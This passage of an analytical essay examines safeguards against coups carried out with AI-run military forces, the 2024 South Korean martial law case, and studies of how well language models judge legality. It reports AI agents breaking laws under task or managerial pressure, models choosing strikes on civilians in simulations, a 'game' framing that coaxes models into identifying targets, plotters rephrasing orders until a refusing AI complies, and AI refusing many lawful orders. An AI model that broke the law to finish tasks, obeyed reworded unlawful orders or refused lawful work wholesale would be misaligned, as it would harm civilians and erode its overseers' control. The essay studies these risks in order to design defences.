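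Petrov himself said "They were lucky it was me on shift that night", which suggests that relying on one person is risky. He was also judging a fact about missiles rather than a point of law. The argument is stronger when there are enough people, in enough separate posts, that a plotter has to persuade many of them.

Human crews are the simplest way to do this. A legislature could require that any force able to operate inside the country have people aboard, or at least people who can each stop a small group of machines, and allow full automation elsewhere. But the crews need real power over what happens. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, warns that a human may appear in the diagram but have no meaningful command, for instance because he doesn't understand the plan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation makes the same point about an operator who must approve a thousand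 targets in a day. Over an eight-hour shift, he would have less than 29 seconds for each.

Even a person with formal control can misunderstand what the machine will do. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation recounts an accident with the Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 Iraq war. After an earlier friendly-fire incident, the Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. An officer then ordered them back to ready status, intending only to prepare, but the system fired automatically and hit friendly forces. A crew meant to stop a coup would need to know which of its controls stopped the vehicles.

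Large deployments could also require several officials to agree. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that orders either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a judicial veto. The requirement could grow with the size of the force, so that one officer could move a company but moving a corps would require four people to each enter a key. To guard against a self-coup, at least one of the four would have to be someone the president could not dismiss. Giving a key to a member of Congress or a judge might conflict with the president's powers as commander in chief, and Congress would probably face a lawsuit.

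If the machines needed a judge's consent to act, an enemy could immobilise them by cutting off contact with the judge. A power only to veto orders would be useless if the judge never heard of the order.

Geofencing would restrict where the machines can operate. A vehicle might compare its position with a stored map and shut down within fifty miles of the capital unless several officials had lifted the restriction. This check would have to run on a component that the commander can't reprogram. An enemy can fake satellite-navigation signals, so the vehicle would need another way to find its position. Missiles can also be fired from outside the boundary, so the restriction should cover where a weapon can strike as well as where it is.

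The remaining proposal is to cap the force that one person can direct. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so a useful cap would have to be small, yet generals must command whole corps in war. A small cap would still let them do this if it applied only to the machines a person can move without anybody else's cooperation. With a cap of 500, a corps of 10,000 machines would need 20 officers, and Rennick could still command the corps, but only through those officers.

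A cap would also limit the damage from hackers. Torges calls this containment and compares it with nuclear command, where states have long had to secure overwhelming force controlled by a few people. The cap fails if all 20 officers give their orders through copies of one compromised model.

These safeguards would also make the AI's own legal judgement less important. In the bomb-threat example, *C2* was 95 because one battalion might bring down the government. If crews and caps made this unlikely enough to cut *C2* to 15, the threshold would rise from 5 to 25 per cent, and the AI could obey more often without putting the country at greater risk. The best reason for combining a narrow refusal rule with reserving posts for people is that an AI that refuses only in clear cases is much safer in an army where one wrong act of obedience can't decide who governs.

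### Who would agree to it

Torges observes that commanders gain from measures that authenticate orders or contain a hacked unit, because those protect their own control. They have reason to resist a rule that requires several people to consent or lets machines refuse, because it constrains them. Unless a legislature imposes it, such a rule typically needs the agreement of the generals and presidents it is meant to restrain.

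Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that the US rules on autonomous weapons rest on a Pentagon directive rather than a statute, so the department could rescind them at any time. It suggests putting caps, shared authorisation and geofencing into law, and notes that Congress has to pass a defence bill every year, which gives supporters a regular opportunity to add them.

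The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to advance a draft bill that could create a single Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, according to War on the Rocks. Without a cap, such a command would put one person above much of the automated force. It could comply with a cap, since its head could still work through many officers.

### The price against a fully automated rival

People are slow, and an army can recruit only a limited number of them. If each vehicle needs a crew of three, 30,000 soldiers can operate 10,000 vehicles. A rival with one supervisor for every 50 machines could run 1.5 million with the same number of people, if its factories could build them. It could also tolerate losing them. Torges warns that once one side automates, the other can be forced to match it.

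Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, said AI tools had already cut processes that once took hours or days to seconds, but he insisted that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot (Arab News). At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that targeting may outpace the people who are supposed to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). ARI considers jammed communications the strongest argument for autonomy. A machine that must wait for a distant official's approval may never receive it, which would leave the machine unable to act.

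Defenders can reply that the safeguards against a coup apply to the decision to send a force, which seldom has to be made in seconds. If a corps needs ten hours to reach the front, spending 20 minutes collecting approvals adds only about 3 per cent to that time. The officials could authorise operations in a particular area for a week, and the machines could then fight there at full speed, even with their communications cut. If the authorisation covered only the front, Rennick could not use it in Washington.

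Keeping a human in charge of individual attacks is harder, but perhaps not as hard as it seems. ARI quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who notes that people need only authorise targets, not steer the weapon. The group wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. It says people need about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness of a situation and benefit from more time up to about seven. One study it cites for these limits tested drivers in automated cars, who had a much simpler job than a missile crew. ARI also says that human control means little when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. Five seconds therefore looks too short, and nobody could judge the legality of a deployment in that time anyway.

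*Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describes the risk that AI systems on the battlefield could set off a rapid and uncontrolled escalation. Requiring a human decision would give governments on both sides a chance to stop. This is a reason for two rivals to slow down together, but it is less persuasive to a government whose enemy has refused to.

The disadvantage of keeping people in command posts also depends on geography. The United States expects to fight its major wars overseas, so it could automate its forces abroad and keep crews in those at home. Bringing the machines back would take days and attract attention. A country that expects an invasion across its own border can't separate its forces this way, because the army it needs to stop an invader could also seize the capital. It would have to rely more on caps and shared consent, and its generals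 would have a stronger case for exemptions.

Forethought concedes that some of its proposals would slow the adoption of military AI, and writes, "Protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition." It therefore favours safeguards that do little to weaken an army. Such safeguards are also more likely to last. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought warns that overly cautious rules are easier for someone seeking power to remove. For example, a president who wanted the crews out of the vehicles around Washington could point to a rival army whose vehicles had no crews.

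## How much protection against coups refusal gives

Keeping people in command posts is worth the drawbacks only if people do stop coups, and their record is mixed. *Coups and regimes*, a statistical study, counts 491 coup attempts, of which 245 succeeded. Each success needed soldiers who went along. Estimating what machine refusal would add therefore requires first understanding why soldiers join a coup or hold back, which depends only partly on the law.

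### Backing the likely winner

For *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, officers on the ground can rarely tell whether a coup will work, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Each therefore tries to guess what the others will do and joins only if he expects the coup to succeed, so the outcome most of them expect is the one that occurs.

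Invented numbers can illustrate how respect for the law affects an officer's choice. Suppose he would lose 10 points by ending up on the losing side, whichever side that is, and he thinks the coup has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding. His expected loss is 4 if he joins and 6 if he resists, so he joins. If he also dislikes breaking the law, and that adds 3 points to the loss from joining, the total is 7 and he resists. But if a broadcast persuades him that the chance is 70 per cent, his expected loss is 6 if he joins and 7 if he resists, so he joins. His respect for the law raises the confidence he needs before joining from 50 to 65 per cent, but above that level he still joins.

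Singh found that coup success correlated strongly with the plotters' ability to make their control look complete and their victory inevitable. The correlation doesn't prove that appearances decide coups, since plotters with more support also find it easier to look in control. Mitchell Sutton, a strategic analyst who reviewed the book, praised its data but noted that the case studies come mainly from Ghana.

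If Singh is right, people who rely on soldiers to stop a General Rennick are relying partly on the soldiers' doubts about whether he will win. A law-following AI has no career to protect and no need to guess who will win, so it would refuse Rennick's order both before and after he announced on television that the government had fallen. An AI that simply obeys him would be just as steady, and would keep fighting for him when the coup started to fail and human troops deserted.

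The machines' design would also affect which side human officers took. Officers who knew that the automated corps would obey Rennick would expect him to win, and many would join him early. If they knew it would refuse, they would have good reason to side against him. This effect would shrink if AI replaced the officers too, a possibility that *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025) discusses.

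### Seoul, 3 December 2024

South Korea's conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, faced a National Assembly controlled by his liberal opponents. At 10:23 p.m. on 3 December 2024, he declared martial law on television, the country's first since 1980, according to Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law*. He said "anti-state forces" were plotting rebellion.

Article 77 of South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war, an armed conflict or a similar national emergency, when he needs troops for a military purpose or to keep public order. Under the stricter form, which Yoon chose, he may take special measures concerning warrants, the press, public assembly and the powers of the executive and the courts, but not those of the legislature. As Improve the News' *South Korea's 2024 Martial Law Crisis* explains, the president can't suspend the Assembly, must notify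 it of the declaration, and must lift martial law if a majority of its members vote for that. The Assembly has 300 seats, so 151 votes would end martial law.

At 11 p.m. a proclamation took effect in the name of General Park An-su, the army chief of staff, whom Yoon had made martial law commander. The *Martial law proclamation by the Martial Law Commander, Army General Park An-Soo* prohibited all political activities, "including those of the National Assembly". Police then kept everyone, including members, out of the Assembly, according to Choi (2026) in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*. Some members climbed the walls. According to a timeline in Dawn, helicopters carrying special forces began to land at about 12:27 a.m., and other troops smashed windows to get in while staff piled up office furniture to stop them.

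Yoon gave some of the orders himself. The Constitutional Court later found that, while too few members had arrived to hold a valid vote, he told units including the special forces to "break down the door and pull out those inside" (The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*). Prosecutors alleged that he also told the head of the Capital Defense Command, Lee Jin-woo, that troops could shoot if necessary to get in (CNA's *South Korea ex-commanders jailed up to 18 years over martial law*). Other soldiers entered the National Election Commission, took the duty officers' phones and photographed the computer system. The Defense Counterintelligence Command tried to locate leading politicians so that it could arrest them.

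The troops never cleared the chamber. At 1:03 a.m. the members present voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and the soldiers began to leave soon afterwards, according to Ahram Online's *24 hours of chaos*. Eighteen of the 190 belonged to Yoon's own party (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). At least one young soldier bowed in apology on his way out, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Yoon did not say he would accept the vote until 4:29 a.m.

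Forethought says that "various commanders" who refused orders probably prevented a greater catastrophe. The Constitutional Court, however, attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and "the passive performance of duties by military and police forces". The judges who tried the senior commanders found that these commanders had sent the troops. They counted in Lee's favour that he had told his soldiers to go unarmed, and in Park's that he had forbidden the special forces to use Tasers or blank rounds. But they attributed the lack of violence by Lee's troops to citizens' resistance and to field officers and soldiers who did as little as they could.

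Stalling is much easier for a soldier than refusing. A soldier who walks slowly towards a door doesn't have to accuse his president of a crime, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that he disobeyed. Stalling also gives the plotter less reason to replace him, because the plotter can still hope the order will be carried out. If an AI had flatly refused at 11 p.m., Yoon would have had two hours before the vote to find somebody else. An AI that obeyed him would have given no protection, because it would have gone through the door as fast as it could.

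### The rulings since

On 4 April 2025 all eight justices then on the Constitutional Court voted to remove Yoon. They found that the emergency the constitution requires did not exist, since he could have fought the Assembly's impeachments and budget cuts through ordinary politics and the courts. Yoon argued that he had declared martial law only as a warning. According to Hong's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, the court did not recognise "warning" martial law and held that a president's own sense of crisis is not enough to justify martial law. The justices also found that Yoon had not let his cabinet deliberate and that the ministers had not signed the declaration.

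That December the court removed the national police chief, Jo Ji-ho, for following the president's unlawful instructions (Yeo, *Top court removes police chief over martial law*, 2025). In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for using soldiers and police in an illegal attempt to seize the Assembly (Associated Press, *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law*, 2026). In August the same court sentenced Kim Hyun-tae, a former special forces commander, to 12 years in prison (The Korea Times, *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role*, 2026), and in September it sentenced the other five officers (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026).

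| Officer | What he did, according to the court | Sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yeo In-hyung, Defense Counterintelligence Command | planned the night in advance and tried to arrest politicians | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo, Capital Defense Command | sent troops to the Assembly and passed on the order to drag members out | 15 years |
| Moon Sang-ho, Defense Intelligence Command | sent troops to the election commission | 12 years |
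| Kim Hyun-tae, 707th Special Missions Group | helped seal off the Assembly | 12 years |
| Park An-su, army chief of staff | issued the proclamation and asked the police to block access | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-keun, Army Special Warfare Command | led the effort to stop the vote, but later testified about it | 9 years |

On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court called the martial law "in itself, unconstitutional and unlawful", but it also made individual convictions harder by requiring prosecutors to strictly prove that a defendant intended to subvert the constitutional order (The Straits Times, *South Korea court orders retrial of ex-PM Han in martial law case*). The justices voted nine to three to send former prime minister Han Duck-soo's case back for retrial on those grounds (WFTV, *South Korea’s top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*). Other courts have acquitted soldiers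 and police officers because prosecutors had not proven intent (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Two years after martial law*, editorial, 3 December). In October a Seoul court also acquitted two former generals accused of helping to plan the operation at a fast-food restaurant (The Korea Herald, *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint*, 2026).

The Seoul High Court is due to rule on Yoon's appeal on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

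### What an AI could have known that night

Yoon was the elected president, and he remained commander in chief until the Assembly suspended his powers on 14 December. He therefore had the authority to command all night, although many of his orders were not valid. A law-following AI running the South Korean army would have had to judge each order separately. It would have found nothing wrong if it had checked only who was giving the orders, but an AI that decided he had forfeited command altogether might have ignored him if North Korea had attacked at 2 a.m.

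| Time | What the AI could have known | Order | What it should have done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:23 p.m. | Yoon has declared martial law on television, with no war or uprising in sight | raise readiness but stay in barracks | obey |
| 11 p.m. | the text of the proclamation | keep members out of the Assembly | refuse |
| about 12:30 a.m. | members are gathering to vote | break into the building | refuse |
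| before 1 a.m. | the session is about to open | pull the members out | refuse |
| around the same time | nobody has a warrant | search the election commission | refuse, with less confidence |
| 1:03 a.m. | the Assembly has voted to end martial law | stay and enforce the proclamation | refuse and withdraw |
| all night | Yoon is still commander in chief | defend the border | obey |

The declaration would have been the hardest part to judge. The AI could have seen that the streets were quiet, but a president may have secret intelligence. It also could not have seen the meeting in Yoon's office, where he told some of his ministers his decision without asking for their opinions. It could have asked for the signed declaration. No such document existed, so the request would have held up the operation until Yoon obtained or forged the signatures. He later falsified the official proclamation to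 hide the steps he had skipped, according to WFTV's account of his July conviction.

Judging legality became much easier at 11 p.m. The AI would only have had to compare the proclamation with Article 77 to see that troops could not lawfully shut the Assembly. It would not have needed to know whether there was an emergency, because the Assembly keeps its power to end martial law even in a real war. This is the best evidence in the Korean case for letting an AI judge legality, because the most dangerous orders were unlawful for a reason that did not depend on any disputed fact.

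The lawfulness of the election commission search would have been less clear. Article 77 allows special measures concerning warrants, so the AI would have had to work out whether Yoon had validly taken any. The Constitutional Court held that the search broke the warrant rule. The AI would have had another reason to refuse because, as Choi reported, Moon's command had no power to investigate civilians in peacetime.

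Between 1:03 and about 4:30 a.m., Yoon was obliged to lift martial law but had not done so. A literal reader of the text might say it was still in force. Orders against the Assembly would have been unlawful even so, since they were already unlawful before the vote. For other orders, such as an order to close a newspaper, the sounder reading is that a president can't use troops to enforce a decree he has a duty to end.

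An AI designed to defer to the courts would have had no ruling to follow, since the Constitutional Court ruled four months later. An AI that refused only manifestly unlawful orders would surely have refused to drag members out of the chamber. But it might have agreed to guard the fence, which looks like ordinary security work, and that could have been enough to block the vote. If 40 of the 190 members who got in had been kept out, the vote would have fallen one short of the 151 it needed. Members were able to climb the fence because human police and soldiers left gaps, and machines might not have. Any list of manifestly unlawful orders therefore has to include orders to keep legislators out of their building, as well as orders to attack them inside it.

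Human police had closed the gates of South Korea's National Assembly, so the gates would have stayed shut even if a military AI had judged every order correctly and refused Yoon's unlawful ones. His opponents would still have needed to climb the walls to get in.

### Ten units or one

Independent human refusal and uniform machine refusal fail in different ways, which a simple calculation can show. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a plot needs 6 of an army's 10 units and each commander decides independently whether to comply, with probability 0.5. The chance that at least six comply is

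(210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1024 ≈ 38 per cent,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways in which exactly six, seven, eight, nine or ten units can comply. The plotter would get all ten units only about once in a thousand attempts, so he would nearly always face some opposition.

Now let one AI run all ten units and refuse 90 per cent of the time. A single attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time, which is much safer. But suppose that the plotter can rephrase the order and try again. If five attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

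1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent,

slightly worse than with the human commanders. Any success also delivers the whole force, with no unit left to oppose him.

The comparison assumes that a plotter who relies on humans gets only one attempt. If he had five, like the plotter who relies on AI, he would succeed 91 per cent of the time. The assumption is reasonable because if a general asks ten commanders to join a coup, one of them will probably report him. An AI that refuses but tells no one lets him try again. If each refusal carried a 50 per cent chance that someone stopped him, his chance of success with AI over five attempts would fall from 41 to about 18 per cent. If the AI reported illegal orders and then locked out the person who gave them, his chance would stay close to 10 per cent.

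Real commanders aren't independent either, as Singh's theory predicts. Suppose that half the time the plotter looks likely to win and each commander complies with probability 0.8, and that otherwise each complies with probability 0.2. The average probability of compliance is still 0.5, but the plot now succeeds about 49 per cent of the time. The chance of getting all ten units rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. Officers who watch one another can behave much like copies of a single model, except that their shared opinion can turn against the plotter within hours.

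An army might try to restore independence by using different models. Suppose five models run two units each, and each model refuses 90 per cent of the time. How much this helps depends on how many units the plotter needs. It also depends on whether a model he has persuaded to comply will keep complying while he works on the others, as the table assumes it will.

| Force | Chance of success, one attempt | Chance of success, five attempts |
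| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI runs every unit | 10% | 41% |
| Five AIs, and the plotter needs three | 0.9% | 33% |
| Five AIs, and the plotter needs only one | 41% | 93% |

Using a variety of models gives excellent protection against a single attempt when the plotter needs most of the army. It gives much less against a plotter who keeps trying, unless his success with one model leads somebody to stop him before he succeeds with the others. If two units are enough to take the capital, variety makes a coup easier, because he can use whichever model obeys. Buying from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, is therefore not enough. When some units obey the plotter, somebody with lawful authority must also be able to order the others to stop them.

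In any case, models from different suppliers may not fail independently. Companies train them on much the same statutes and court decisions, so one well-drafted legal memo might mislead them all. If there were a 5 per cent chance of that, adding suppliers could not bring the risk below 5 per cent.

### Whether a plotter would try

Data on coup attempts leave out the coups that plotters were deterred from attempting. *Coups and regimes* infers from the rarity of attempts and their high success rate that plotters move only when the odds look good. Much of the protection from refusal could therefore come from deterring plotters before they give any order. Forethought makes a similar point about safeguards in general, that leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity.

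A plotter who fears failure four times as much as he wants power will wait until he thinks he has at least an 80 per cent chance of success. If he believes that the army's AI will refuse him nine times in ten, he won't try. His belief matters more than the true rate, so a government that wanted to deter him would have to show publicly that its machines refuse illegal orders, convincingly enough to persuade a general who knows them well. But if he suffers nothing when an order is refused, he has little reason not to try, however poor the odds. Reporting refusals is therefore as important for deterrence as it was in the earlier calculation.

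Yoon's case is a warning against relying too much on deterrence. The constitution let 151 legislators end his plan, and prosecutors could seek the death penalty for it, but he still went ahead with what the Associated Press called a "poorly-planned power grab". Deterrence works on plotters who estimate their chances well, but the army still needs a system that will refuse orders from those who overestimate them.

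A more careful plotter would look for a way around the AI's refusal. He might rely on human police, or on a small guard if he thought it could hold the capital while the army did nothing. A president could also have the AI replaced or retrained before giving any illegal order. That would take longer than a night and require engineers, contracts and tests, so more people would have a chance to notice. But they would have to recognise it as preparation for a coup, and he could call it a routine upgrade.

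## How well AI systems judge what the law requires

An AI can refuse an illegal order only if it recognises the order as illegal. The 90 per cent refusal rate in the coup calculations was invented, and no published test appears to have measured a real one. Researchers have instead tested language models on law exams, on vaguely worded rules, in the role of a judge and as agents with a task to finish. Recent models do well in exams but much worse when obeying the law would get in the way of the task.

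### Exams and wording

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while its later o3 model earned several A+ grades. On LegalBench, a widely used set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports both comparisons.

The proceedings also explain why high scores may not carry over to practice. Test questions can leak into a model's training data. Law differs between countries, and even the largest law firms file briefs with errors. Judges often leave part of their reasoning out of their opinions, so a model trained on opinions learns only part of how judges decide. Exam questions also supply the facts, whereas General Rennick's AI would have to find them out.

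A model that answers correctly once may also change its answer when someone rewords the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a car's navigation system counts as an "accessory", and worded each question in nine ways. Some versions only changed "yes or no" to "no or yes" or reversed the order of two options, while others asked whether the model disagreed with a statement. Models contradicted themselves at least once in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4 was fully consistent in only five disputes, though it gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine versions in about half of the 138.

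These results are out of date. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and most of the other models were small and had little training beyond the basics. The models also answered yes or no immediately, whereas newer models can reason at length first. Some of the double negatives would have confused people too.

The test for a manifestly unlawful order depends on what a person of ordinary understanding would know, so an AI that refuses only such orders has to predict how ordinary people would see them. Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with more than 1,300 people who had judged the same disputes. GPT-4's answers predicted the majority view 83 per cent of the time, but only after the researchers had used the human answers to set the cut-off. Always guessing that the policy covered the loss would have been right 61 per cent of the time. The Cambridge proceedings cite more encouraging work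 on negligence, in which models, like human jurors, gave more weight to whether a precaution was common than to what it cost.

Different models may also read the same rule differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) begins with GPT-4 operating an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. Earlier passengers had mentioned a lockdown against a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed not to know about it asked for the lobby, the model shut the doors and kept them inside. It later let them out, reasoning that holding them longer might do more harm than good.

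In their main experiment, they adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They asked five open-weight models (models that anyone can download), made by Alibaba, Meta and Google, whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The researchers measured disagreement by its entropy,

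*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of models that gave each verdict. With logarithms to base 2, *H* is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two.

He and colleagues then took the five most disputed rules and told all the models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly. This usually reduced disagreement. The rules were vaguer than most statutes (one required a reply to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit"), and models that agree can still all be wrong. But the result suggests that Congress should tell a military AI how to interpret the law as well as which laws to follow. Without such instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings, which would make an AI refuse more often when applying a ban on using troops but deploy troops more often when applying the Insurrection Act.

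### Models in the role of a judge

Models apply clear rules more strictly than human judges do. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Each had to decide an appeal in an international war crimes case. The experimenters varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. The defendant's character swayed the human judges somewhat but not the model, as Eric Posner explained in a lecture in April 2026, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

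Posner described another experiment, in which human judges and AI models chose which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error. The tasks differed from those in the insurance study, which may explain the apparent conflict between the results. Choice of law has rules to apply, while the insurance disputes depended on the meaning of vague words and the researchers kept changing the question.

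Strictness would be useful against a coup. An AI that ignores sympathy would not treat Rennick's status as a war hero or the president's unpopularity as an excuse. But strictness could also make the AI worse at predicting what a court would do, since human judges consider more than the rules. In later experiments covering about 50,000 decisions, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were all more rigid than laypeople and legal professionals. Asking the models to predict a judge's decision rather than decide for themselves made them only somewhat less rigid.

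Posner also doubts that the reasons a model gives are the ones that led to its decision. This weakens any plan to check an AI's refusals by reading its explanations. He would rather have a human "flip the coin so we can argue about it" in close cases.

### Breaking the law to finish a task

A model may know the law and still break it. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models office tasks in areas such as data protection, copyright and consumer law. None of the requests was malicious, and an agent could carry out each one legally or illegally. The researchers wrote 60 requests, expanded them to 600 by rewording, and ran each ten times. The share of runs without an illegal action ranged from 38.1 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3 14B to 55.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

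The researchers then added the text of the relevant EU laws to Gemini's instructions and told it to comply, which made almost no difference. If that holds for newer models, giving Rennick's AI the text of the Insurrection Act would not be enough to make it follow the Act. The test has weaknesses. The rewording made some requests worse, and in one category the models used the necessary tool in only about 30 per cent of runs, so the researchers had to discard the rest. All seven models date from 2025.

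More recent evidence suggests the problem persists. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for a company. Financial incentives, demands from managers, pressure from employees and news of how others had fared each caused large failures to follow the rules. The effect of managers' demands is especially worrying for military AI, which would take orders from commanders. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' accounts of their training predicted how a model would behave. Stating the penalty for a violation could backfire, because a model might weigh it against the gains and decide to break the rule. O'Keefe and his co-authors feared that an AI henchman would reason the same way.

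The test closest to a military setting used models that companies have since replaced. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each run, one model played six countries in an air conflict over 14 turns, and each country could take three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes that the law of war forbids, on purely civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

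| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 |

A run allowed up to 252 actions, so even Llama's civilian strikes made up less than 2 per cent of the possible total, but they were enough to produce a violation in most of its runs. The models also chose more harmful strikes as the crises went on. The average number of civilian deaths that Drinkall assigned to a strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A model that passes a short test might therefore do worse in a long crisis. But the models chose their own targets, so the experiment did not test whether they would refuse an order from someone else.

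Newer military tests mostly measure things other than how well AI judges legality. Kenneth Payne of King's College London designed simulated crises to study escalation, and AI used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of scenarios, according to Salon. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) describes a November report by the testing company Vals AI, which said that about half of commercial models would identify military targets when asked, and nearly all would if told it was for a game.

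Tests of whether agents obey the law are still rare. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks do not systematically test whether agents stay within legal limits in real use. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) says that a test which looks only at results will miss things the agent failed to do, such as verifying consent. Rennick's AI could make this kind of mistake by occupying the Capitol without checking for the president's proclamation, and a tester who saw only that the deployment was orderly would not notice.

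### Why a constitutional crisis is harder

None of these studies tested models on whether a general may lawfully send troops to a capital. Very few court decisions cover that question, partly because judges have avoided it, so models have little to learn from. The few famous cases also make poor tests because the rulings may be in a model's training data. For example, a model might repeat the outcome of the Korean Constitutional Court's ruling against President Yoon without applying the law to the facts.

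An AI with perfect legal knowledge could still misjudge an order, because the facts are also in dispute. An exam candidate is told whether there is a rebellion, but in a real crisis the president may claim to have secret intelligence of one, and whether the order is lawful may depend on whether he is telling the truth.

Lawyers may disagree in good faith even when they accept the same facts. According to Lawfare, US courts have used three different tests for whether soldiers have broken the Posse Comitatus Act: whether the soldiers regulated, forbade or compelled someone's conduct, whether they took a direct and active part in law enforcement, and whether their activity pervaded that of civilian officials. Suppose soldiers drive hundreds of police officers to a protest and fly drones overhead, while the police make every arrest. The soldiers have probably not compelled anyone or taken a direct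 part, but a judge might find that their activity pervaded that of the police. Lawfare criticises a recent opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel for ignoring these cases and relying on a 1978 memo.

When experts disagree about whether an order is lawful, a tester has no agreed answer to mark an AI against. If six out of ten experts think a deployment is illegal, marking the AI right for refusing and wrong for obeying would be misleading. The tester could instead check whether the AI recognised that the case was close and asked for a ruling. Waiting for a court to settle the matter may not help, because people may dispute its ruling, as they did in Honduras.

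### One unlawful order in 10,000

Even a very accurate AI could refuse far more lawful orders than unlawful ones, because seizures of power are rare. Suppose one order in 10,000 is part of an unlawful seizure of power, and the AI correctly judges 99 per cent of both lawful and unlawful orders. Out of a million orders, 100 are unlawful and 999,900 are lawful. The AI refuses 99 of the unlawful orders and 9,999 of the lawful ones, or about 100 lawful orders for each unlawful one.

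More generally, let *b* be the share of orders that are unlawful, *d* the share of unlawful orders that the AI refuses, and *f* the share of lawful orders that it refuses. Then

lawful orders refused per unlawful order caught = *f*(1 − *b*) / (*db*).

When *b* is tiny, this number is large unless *f* is tiny too. In the example, a refused order has only about a 1 per cent chance of being unlawful, which is below even the 5 per cent threshold for refusing the order to clear a legislature. If 99 of every 100 refusals were false alarms, commanders would soon demand a way to override the AI. Overall accuracy is a poor measure because an AI that obeyed every order would be right 99.99 per cent of the time but would never stop a coup.

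A refused order is much more likely to be unlawful if the AI reviews only rare, high-stakes domestic orders, such as moving a large unit into the capital or jamming a legislature's communications. Suppose 2,000 of the million orders are of this kind, including all 100 unlawful ones. With the same accuracy, the AI still catches 99 unlawful orders but refuses only 19 lawful ones, so a refused order is 84 per cent likely to be unlawful.

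But these 2,000 orders would include the hardest legal questions, so 99 per cent is probably too optimistic. The table also shows the results at 90 per cent.

| Orders reviewed | Accuracy | Unlawful orders caught | Lawful orders refused | Lawful refused per unlawful caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all 1,000,000 | 99% | 99 | 9,999 | 101 |
| all 1,000,000 | 90% | 90 | 99,990 | 1,111 |
| 2,000 domestic | 99% | 99 | 19 | 0.2 |
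| 2,000 domestic | 90% | 90 | 190 | 2.1 |

In this example, narrowing the review helps more than raising the AI's accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent. It also leaves few enough refusals for people to check each one.

The narrow review works only if the unlawful orders are among those it covers. If 20 of the 100 unlawful orders reached the machines as routine instructions to drive to certain coordinates, the AI would never examine them, and at 99 per cent accuracy it would catch about 79 of the 100. Its mistakes might also come all at once, during a real insurrection, even if its average error rate was low. The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the AI.

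### Officers as constitutional lawyers

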